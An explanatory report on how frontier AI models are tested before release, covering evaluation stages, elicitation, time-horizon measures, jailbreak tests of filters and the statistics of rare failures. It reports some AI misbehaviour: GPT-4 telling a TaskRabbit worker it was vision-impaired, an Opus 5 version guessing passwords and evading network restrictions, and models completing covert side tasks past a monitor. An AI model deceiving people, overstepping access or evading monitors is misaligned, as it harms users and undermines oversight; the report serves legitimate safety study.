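# Testing frontier AI models before release, and who oversees it

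## What is a pre-deployment evaluation, and where does it come on the way to release?

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model before its developer releases it. Testers give the model questions or tasks, record what it does and score the results. They look for harm a person could do with the model's help, harm the model could cause without being asked to, and weaknesses in its safeguards. The tests matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are at or near the highest level of capability of their time. These models come mainly from a few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies do most of the testing themselves, and nonprofit groups and government institutes do some of it.

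The phrase "pre-deployment" suggests one exam before one launch. Real models reach people in steps, and developers run some checks at each. Anthropic and OpenAI divide the path differently, but it looks roughly like this:

| Stage | Who can use the model | Usual checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Researchers | Automated tests on saved versions, monitoring of behaviour |
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and systems | Tests of behaviour before access widens, monitoring of use |
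| Early access | Chosen customers, partners and outside testers | Outside safety tests, attacks on the protections, customer feedback |
| Public release | Anyone who accepts the terms | Final tests, a published report, monitoring after launch |
| Updates | The same public | New tests when the model, its tools or its protections change |

### One model's path

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, shows the early stages unusually clearly. During training, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints or, at Anthropic, snapshots. The developer reports the model's tests and its release decision in a system card. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company ran its automated tests for chemical and biological risk on several snapshots and reported the highest score from any of them. It also tested a helpful-only model,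 a version without refusal training, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have answered.

Slower tests, such as sessions in which biology experts try to draw dangerous help out of the model, used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. Those experts did not test the model that Anthropic's partners later received. Anthropic says the earlier version scored comparably on the automated tests. That is decent evidence, but it means relying on the automated tests to justify applying the slower tests' results to the later model.

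Checks during training can also affect whether training continues. Developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will add protections or stop. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. OpenAI's Astra became the first model at the Critical level in September 2026. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model, given suitable tools and access, could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without human direction. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier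 run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its ideal is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

After training, a model enters internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems use it. A "pre-deployment" evaluation can therefore take place while the model is already in use inside the company. Mythos Preview reached internal deployment on 24 February 2026. Early signs in training had pointed to very strong abilities, and Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own infrastructure. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely. When Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, versions of the model had been in use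 internally for six weeks.

OpenAI also requires a safety review at this point. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a review before moving to each new stage, according to a summary by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Internal deployment is a large step because the model leaves its isolated research environment and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI had already found that limited internal use can reveal failures its tests missed, as it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

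Early access lets selected outsiders use the model before release too. Some are customers who try it on their own work. For Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, they included the companies Harvey, bolt.new, Shopify and Lovable, and Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* credits such customers with shaping the released version. Others are safety testers, who look for dangers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, for tests on cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

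Anthropic stopped at this stage with Mythos Preview and did not make it generally available. Its testing had shown that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, so Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began offering a successor model of the same class to the public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release covers two products with the same weights, which are the numbers in a model that are set by training. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra filters for cybersecurity, biology and some other areas. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant filters lifted, and only vetted partners can use it. Anthropic tested the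 filters as well as the model, partly through a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses.

The June card also had to address Anthropic's published risk reports, which are written arguments about the level of risk from all its models together. When a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last risk report, the company's policy requires it to explain how the new model changes the argument, and it usually does so in the system card.

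Developers can change an AI system after release. Two days after launching Fable 5 in June, Anthropic changed the filter that hinders people from using it to develop rival frontier models. The filter now passes such requests to one of the company's Opus models, and Anthropic updated the system card to match. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing again after changes such as a major model update, a new tool like web search, or a new option for customers to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). It also suggests testing again after outside advances, such as new software for running AI agents, which can bring out new abilities in an unchanged model.

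OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also allows for risk assessment after deployment. Under EU rules, the company reconsiders at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but give different answers to the same request. To explain this, testers distinguish between a model's capability (what it can do), its propensity (what it tends to do), and its safeguards (the measures that stop anyone from using its dangerous abilities).

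An assistant that handles somebody's email might be able to write a message that would pass for one from a bank, which is a capability. It might also tend to claim that it has sent a reply when it has not, which is a propensity. A filter that catches the fake bank message before it goes out is a safeguard.

A capability matters for safety only in relation to a threat model, a description of who or what could cause harm with the model, and by what steps. One of Anthropic's threat models, CB-1, concerns people with a basic technical background who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help them. To find out, testers have to get the model to show the most it can do, which they call elicitation. If they do this badly, they get a false negative, a result that misses a real danger.

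Tests of propensity differ in that they don't push the model to its limit. Anthropic's public summaries on its Transparency Hub (2026) describe about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5. A second AI model checked the records for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattery or falsely claiming to have finished a task. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes other methods used alongside fixed tests of this sort, including monitoring models in training and in use.

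Safeguards need to be tested separately from the model, as the June release shows. On cybersecurity tasks that require writing working attacks, Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its filters detect such tasks and redirect them to that older model. A tester with access only to Fable 5 would have been mainly testing the filters and would have learned very little about the model underneath. But the Mythos 5 score is the relevant one if somebody steals the weights or gets past the filters.

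These categories overlap. A refusal is a propensity, because it is a trained habit of the model, but developers also rely on it as a safeguard. A single score can mix all of the categories. Anthropic tested whether its models could carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching them. In a version where the monitor could not see the model's written reasoning, the small Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Anthropic attributes the low figure partly to Haiku 5.5 often declining to try and partly to the monitor catching most of its attempts. The 6% figure alone would not have been enough to tell whether the small model was less able, less inclined or easier to catch.

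### Evaluation, assessment, audit and oversight

An evaluation measures a model, and either the developer or an outsider can carry it out. When an outsider measures the model, or reviews the developer's own measurements, this is a third-party assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes these assessments by purpose. In some, the outsider confirms the developer's work, for example by rerunning the same tests or checking whether the conclusions follow from the results. In others, it tests the developer's safety claims with methods it chooses itself. In a third kind, it supplies expertise or extra staff that the company lacks, and is not really checking the company.

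An audit is outside verification of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. The Frontier Model Forum leaves auditing out of its account of third-party assessment, but the distinction is not always clear, because a reviewer who compares a company's tests with the company's own requirements is doing something close to an audit. Testers and auditors need to see different things. To assess the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, a tester would want the model, while an auditor would want the records, to establish whether the review came before staff had wide access, whether it followed the company's procedure and who signed it off.

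Developers use the word "audit" loosely. Anthropic's "automated behavioral audit" and OpenAI's "adversarial auditing" both test how a model behaves, so they are evaluations.

Oversight is the power to demand changes or stop a release, and it can exist without any measuring. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. An outside tester without such power can only report alarming results to the people who have it, or to the public if its contract allows. The AI Security Institute wrote after its first year of work that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe, even if the results were good.

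### How outside testing began

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, made outside testing widely known. The company had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022, according to the model's system card, cited in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. One group, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself, gather resources, stay hidden on a server and carry out phishing attacks. In one exercise, under a researcher's supervision, the model got past a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) by hiring a worker on the gig platform TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it was a person with impaired vision.

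The testers concluded that the versions they had seen did not appear able to replicate on their own and become hard to shut down. They had no chance to fine-tune the model, which might have brought out more ability. They published their own account on 17 March, now listed as METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), and in December 2023 the team became METR, an independent nonprofit. Their work on GPT-4 introduced a new kind of check, in which outsiders test for one specific dangerous ability before launch and the developer reports the findings. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that "We are committed to independent auditing of our technologies", but the testing of GPT-4 was a third-party assessment of a model, which is much less than an audit.

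Governments began testing too in November 2023, when Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025). The United States set up a counterpart, and the two agreed to begin joint testing. In its first year, the British institute published results on four large language models and ran several tests before release. As a state body, it had knowledge of national security threats that private groups lack, and it could repeat its tests on successive models so that ministers could follow the trend. To fit its work into the short time before a launch, the institute planned to start with automated tests that take a few days. Worrying results would lead to one or two weeks of more labour-intensive testing, and the most serious cases to several weeks of work with experts and sometimes human volunteers.

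In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen AI companies jointly pledged to set thresholds in advance for severe risks and to publish how they would keep their models below them. A few companies were already doing this. OpenAI, for example, had published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2025). At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU recognised that governments had a role in defining such thresholds. The companies' pledge was voluntary, however, and each company set its own thresholds and judged whether a model had crossed them.

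## How do testers work out what a new model could do?

Testers begin with a harm that worries them and work towards a judgement about one particular model. Companies differ in the details, but the usual order is roughly this:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | Knowledge of how someone could cause a harm | The abilities the harm would require |
| Capability threshold | Those abilities, and a view of how much risk is acceptable | A level at which the developer must act |
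| Choice of tasks | The threshold | Exercises that stand in for the real harm |
| Elicitation | The model, with tools, time and computing power | The best work testers can get from it |
| Scoring | That work, and people's results on similar tasks | Scores with a human yardstick |
| Tests of safeguards | The protected model, and people or programs trying to misuse it | Weaknesses, and the effort it took to find them |
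| Tests of behaviour | The model, in situations where it could misbehave | Rates and examples of misbehaviour |
| Risk judgement | All these results, plus experience of using the model | A written conclusion about risk and protections |

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, covers all eight steps. Opus 5 was not the company's most capable model, so Anthropic left out some of the slower tests. It did run them for Claude Mythos 5.1, a stronger model that followed in September.

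### From a harm to a set of tasks

Anthropic's threat model CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones. Anthropic reasons that new weapons currently depend on a small number of world-leading specialists, so testers should check whether a model could replace one of them. A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to take a new weapon from design to deployment without such a specialist.

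Another threat model concerns AI that automates research, including AI research itself, so quickly that it endangers international security. A model crosses the threshold for this threat if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up the company's progress. To judge the speedup, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace that it can attribute to AI.

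Testers can't measure these harms directly. They can't have a model build and release a weapon, and a company would need a long record of its work to know that its research had doubled in speed. Testers therefore choose tasks that stand in for parts of each harm, and decide in advance what score on each task would be notable.

For CB-1, Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long exercises in planning virology work, where Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.59 on a virology quiz with images, where the threshold was the experts' average of 0.221. In a third test, it had to design DNA that the screening at gene-synthesis companies would miss. It succeeded for 7 of 10 viruses, but even the lower level of concern required all 10.

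Passing these marks is different from crossing the threshold, which depends on what would happen in the real world. Anthropic found it hard to say with confidence whether Opus 5 had CB-1 capabilities. It applied the protections as though the model had them, which made the answer less important.

A test is also of little use if the model has seen the answers in training. For its CB-2 tests, Anthropic therefore got unpublished genetic sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. Irregular, a security company, keeps its set of simulated hacking operations private for the same reason.

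### Getting the model's best work

A poor result can mean a weak model or a weak test, so testers work hard at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The simplest method is to give the model tools and time. One of Dyno's tasks starts with RNA sequences and a measured score for each. The model has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Anthropic gave Opus 5 a graphics processor, scientific software, two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). In a second version, the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and graded reports of eight earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in the September card that the extra help improved Opus 5's results on every measure but one.

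Testers also let the model try more than once. If it succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, it has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. The average result measures reliability, while the best attempt is closer to what a patient attacker could get.

Models sometimes stop early, which can hide some of their ability from testers. ExploitBench is a set of 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. In one version of the test, the testing software told Opus 5 to continue whenever it stopped before its limit of 300 turns. This raised the model's average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 measured steps towards a full attack, so stopping early had hidden only a little of its ability.

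Refusals can hide much more, so testers use helpful-only versions. But the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or did poorly on a small share of dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic also suspected that some of that version's scientific weaknesses were worse than the final model's, and this modestly lowered the company's confidence in its conclusions.

Testers can go further than prompts and tools by fine-tuning the model, either on examples that resemble the test or to make it stop refusing. Someone who stole the weights could do the same, so testing without fine-tuning may understate what the stolen model could do.

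A model's test score is a minimum estimate of what it can do, however hard testers try to draw out its abilities. The AI Security Institute allowed Opus 5 up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its hacking tests, and still thought a higher limit would probably improve the results.

### Automated suites for hacking and AI research

In an automated suite, a program gives the model a series of tasks and checks the results. This method suits hacking tasks because a program can detect whether an attack worked.

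Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, built one test suite from flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla has since fixed. The model being tested receives 50 groups of crashes that an earlier Claude model found, and a copy of part of the browser without some of its defences. It has to turn a crash into an attack that reads a secret and copies it to another folder. It gets five tries at each group, or 250 in all.

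A second suite, OSS-Fuzz, comes without clues. It covers about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects, and the model has to find a flaw in an up-to-date program before it can build an attack. Scores run from 0.2 for causing a crash to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next. Anthropic turned the models' safeguards off for both suites:

| Model | Full Firefox attacks, out of 250 tries | OSS-Fuzz targets with any success | OSS-Fuzz targets with the top score |
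| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 38.5% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 | 80% | 13 |

Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but was much worse at turning them into working attacks. However, the AI Security Institute found the two models about equally capable when it tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks. On one network, the model completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. The institute's networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so attacking them may depend less on the skill that Opus 5 lacked. They also have no defenders responding to attacks. The two sets of results are compatible, but each alone would give a different idea of how the models compare.

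Suites that test AI research skills work in much the same way. In one task, the model speeds up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of human work, and Opus 5 achieved a 449-fold speed-up.

Anthropic originally used these tasks to rule out danger. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that it lacked the skills to speed up research much. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model could speed up research, because real research also involves choosing what to work on. Opus 5 beat the top human marks on all but two of the tasks, so they could no longer rule out danger, and Anthropic didn't run them for Mythos 5.1.

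Testers have had to look for harder tasks. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five such tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

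### Measuring tasks in human time

A score means more when people have done the same task. Dyno had given its RNA task to 57 people skilled in both machine learning and biology, and told them to spend no more than two or three hours on it. Anthropic's first threshold was the 75th percentile of their scores. Opus 5 passed it on both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human at predicting the scores of the highest-scoring sequences.

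This comparison works for one task, while METR's time horizon is meant to put many tasks on a common scale, based on how long each one takes a person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, from picking out a file type in a few seconds to projects of many hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the researchers calculated the human time as the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took, and estimated it for the rest. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

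They fitted a curve to each model's results. With logarithms to base 2, its formula is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length counts as an equal step.

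Suppose a model has a horizon of 2 hours and a b of 0.6, and it tries a task that takes a person 8 hours. The difference log₂ 2 − log₂ 8 is 1 − 3, or −2, because the task is two doublings longer than the horizon. Multiplying by b gives −1.2, and 1/(1 + exp(1.2)) is about 0.23, so the model has a 23% chance of success. On a half-hour task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon, its chance is 77%.

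A model's time horizon is shorter when testers require a higher success rate. The same formula gives this model an 80% chance of success on a task of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can run, and a model with that horizon may still fail some shorter tasks. The figure also depends on whose time METR measures. On a small set of problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better, so a two-hour task is best understood as one that takes a skilled newcomer two hours.

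The measure became popular because it showed a clear trend. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, while OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025. Over that period, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

Then METR began to run out of tasks long enough to test new models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The suite had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had only guessed how long a human would take. A developer could hardly base a threshold on such an uncertain estimate.

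Statisticians have also questioned whether multiplying a task's length by the same factor always adds the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

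The growth trend is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, examined the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that models' progress in AI R&D was also becoming harder to measure. In one of the added tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A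 long time horizon on software tasks that a computer can check is therefore only partial evidence that a model could run a research project.

### Trials with people

Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person, which automated suites can't show because the person may ask poor questions or miss the model's mistakes. As McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) explain in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, these studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as web search. Many are randomised controlled trials.

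On a biology task, testers might give two groups the same number of hours to plan a laboratory procedure. They assign people to the groups at random because otherwise the better biologists might end up in the same one. Both groups can search the web, but only one can also use a helpful-only model. Specialists then grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If the average grade is 25 out of 100 without the model and 50 with it, the model has doubled the score.

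For its Claude 4 models, Anthropic ran a controlled trial with human participants on acquiring and planning biological weapons. It ran no such trials for Opus 5 because it judged that the model's capabilities didn't go beyond those of Mythos 5. It used human participants again for Mythos 5.1, and two related exercises show what participants can add to testing.

In the first, five teams of PhD-level biologists and experts in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists using the model could largely make up for their lack of expertise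 on this task.

The result is striking, but it comes from only five teams. All of them had the model, so the exercise can't show how well the generalists would have done without it. The only evidence on that is the opinion of seven of the nine participants, who thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

In the second exercise, experts worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 meant rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the help would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The ratings varied too much to be more than a rough guide, but nobody gave the model a 4. This fits Anthropic's conclusion that the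 model couldn't replace the specialists in the CB-2 threat model.

### Attacks on the safeguards

Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A quick check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps determine whether it is blocked. Testers try to get past these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts or other techniques for defeating a model's protections.

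Some attackers are programs. Anthropic used a helpful-only model that could call the protected model up to 400 times per session. The attacking model could see which requests the filters had blocked and then try another approach. The tasks included ransomware and stealing data, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. The success rate was very low.

Outside experts also attacked the filters. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours on a set of example tasks and completed one, using prompts tailored to that task. 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and completed none. Anthropic judges a jailbreak by how much it adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By those standards, a jailbreak that works on only one task is far less serious than one that works on every task.

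These results show that skilled people couldn't easily break the filters in a few days or weeks, but not what a determined group could do in months. Anthropic doesn't expect the filters to be perfect.

Testers also have to check that safeguards let harmless work through. Fable 5's filters had blocked a lot of ordinary security work, so Anthropic allowed Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, a routine task for software engineers. Anthropic still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need help.

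### Why results are needed with and without safeguards

Testing a model without its safeguards shows how much harm could follow if they failed, while testing it with them shows how likely they are to hold. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) used four models, now old, to show why neither test can replace the other.

The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough to avoid refusals. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the original questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A test of knowledge alone would not have shown this difference. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the original questions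 correctly, so somebody who got past its refusals would have gained less than from o1.

In a recent example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards that protect the released product, and found that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The company also found the model's cybersecurity safeguards about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. These results suggest that safety in this area depends heavily on the safeguards, so their failure would matter more.

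DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that independent groups could benchmark only the protected version of Fable 5, whose filters interfered with some of their prompts.

### Situations that offer a chance to misbehave

Tests of behaviour need a different design, because a model asked directly about honesty will mostly just promise to be honest. Testers give the model a job, some tools and an opportunity to do something wrong. For example, they might ask it to make a program pass checks that contradict each other. The model can report that the task is impossible, or it can secretly change the checks and claim success. Another AI model usually reads and scores the records, because there are far too many for people to read.

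Anthropic used roughly 2,000 such scenarios for Opus 5.5 (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, 2026). It had recently added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026).

Tests need to be realistic because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. For Opus 5, Anthropic therefore built tests with real company code, based on real internal sessions that had offered especially good opportunities to undermine its safety work. In Anthropic's automated audit of overall behaviour, Opus 5 scored better than any earlier Claude model.

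Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model before release. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, Opus 5 tried to get around filters or network restrictions, or to reach a service it wasn't authorized to use. In one case, an earlier version of the model was accidentally logged out and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic found that in these cases the model was trying to finish its task and had no separate goal. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean a hundred such attempts in a million responses.

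### The written judgement

Testers have no formula for turning all these results into a decision. On the automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 less capable for CB-2, because it tended to get lost in checking its own work. The main example was an experiment that gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. In one run, Opus 5 dropped the requirement to avoid the nearly identical protein and delivered 17 designs, and in another it delivered none.

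This kind of long, open-ended work is close to what the CB-2 threat model describes, so the experiment was relevant. But it consisted of only three runs, and the two with Opus 5 used an early version. As a result of the judgement, Anthropic released Opus 5 with the same level of biological protection as the older Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 had stricter safeguards. Two months later, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the stricter set.

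For AI research, the most important evidence came from Anthropic's own staff, who had used Opus 5 extensively. It didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on an index based on 40 benchmarks, against 161.3 for Mythos 5, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic's internal measures, which it publishes only in part, showed no sustained doubling of research speed.

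Sometimes a model reaches a set score and the developer still can't draw a conclusion. In a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to show differences between strong models, and because the targets were simulated people.

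The longest written judgements are in the companies' risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, breaks the argument about misaligned models into separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that severe misalignment across many situations, unknown to the company, is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. In July, it had called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low", but it raised this to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

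### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

Readers outside the company can check such judgements only if the developer reports how it ran the tests. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a reporting standard, for this purpose after consulting 23 experts. Its first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological abilities. The checklist has 28 questions, some of them alternatives, under six headings:

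- Threat relevance: the threat model behind the test, the results that would show that a model has or lacks the ability, and an example question with a response.
- Construction and grading: the number and type of questions, the origin of the marking criteria, and how well human graders agree with each other or whether anyone compared an automated grader with people.
- Elicitation: the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the methods for getting its best work.
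- Performance: the average or best score, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Human baseline: who the people were, how testers recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's. Without a baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another comparison.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, predictions about models in the near future, the time staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

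STREAM is a standard for reports, so a developer could satisfy it by describing a bad test honestly. That would still help readers see that the test was bad. Anthropic's account of the RNA task in the Opus 5 card includes much of what McCaslin and colleagues ask for, such as the 57 people, the eight attempts and the time limits. Anthropic also warns that its 24-hour version isn't comparable with the human results, because the people had no earlier attempts to learn from.

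Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body alongside the results.

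## Why can a model pass its tests and still be dangerous?

The simplest reason is that people use a model far more after its release than testers can beforehand. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that testers see it at least once in 10,000 tests is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000, which is about 1%. If people then use the model 100 million times, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times on average.

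Clean tests put an upper limit on how common the behaviour is likely to be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 events in 100 million uses. Testers would need about three million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million.

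Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the tests resemble real use. Users make requests that testers never thought of, and attackers search for weak points.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers can learn more from a small test if they record more than pass or fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might refuse it every time, or it might comply once in a thousand attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that a model complies with each request, which they called the elicitation probability. Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so the researchers studied how the highest probability grows with the number of requests.

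Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. The researchers found that each time n grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by roughly the same factor. They fitted this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended it to larger values of n.

Suppose that Q(100) is 0.03% and Q(1,000) is 1.8%. Then −log Q, using natural logarithms, halves from about 8 to about 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 2 for 10,000 requests and 1 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 14% and 37%. So even if the model refused nearly everything in the test, we would expect one of 100,000 requests to work more than a third of the time.

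To check the method, the researchers generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst request were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

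A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but an estimate that rough is still much more informative than a clean test result alone. The bigger problem is that the small and large sets came from the same source. Real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and Jones and colleagues did not test that. Most of their experiments also measured only the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because measuring every useful answer would have taken much more computation.

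### Weak elicitation

Running more tests doesn't help if refusals hide the model's ability in all of them. OpenAI tests models with 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.4 scored 65%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 83.8%.

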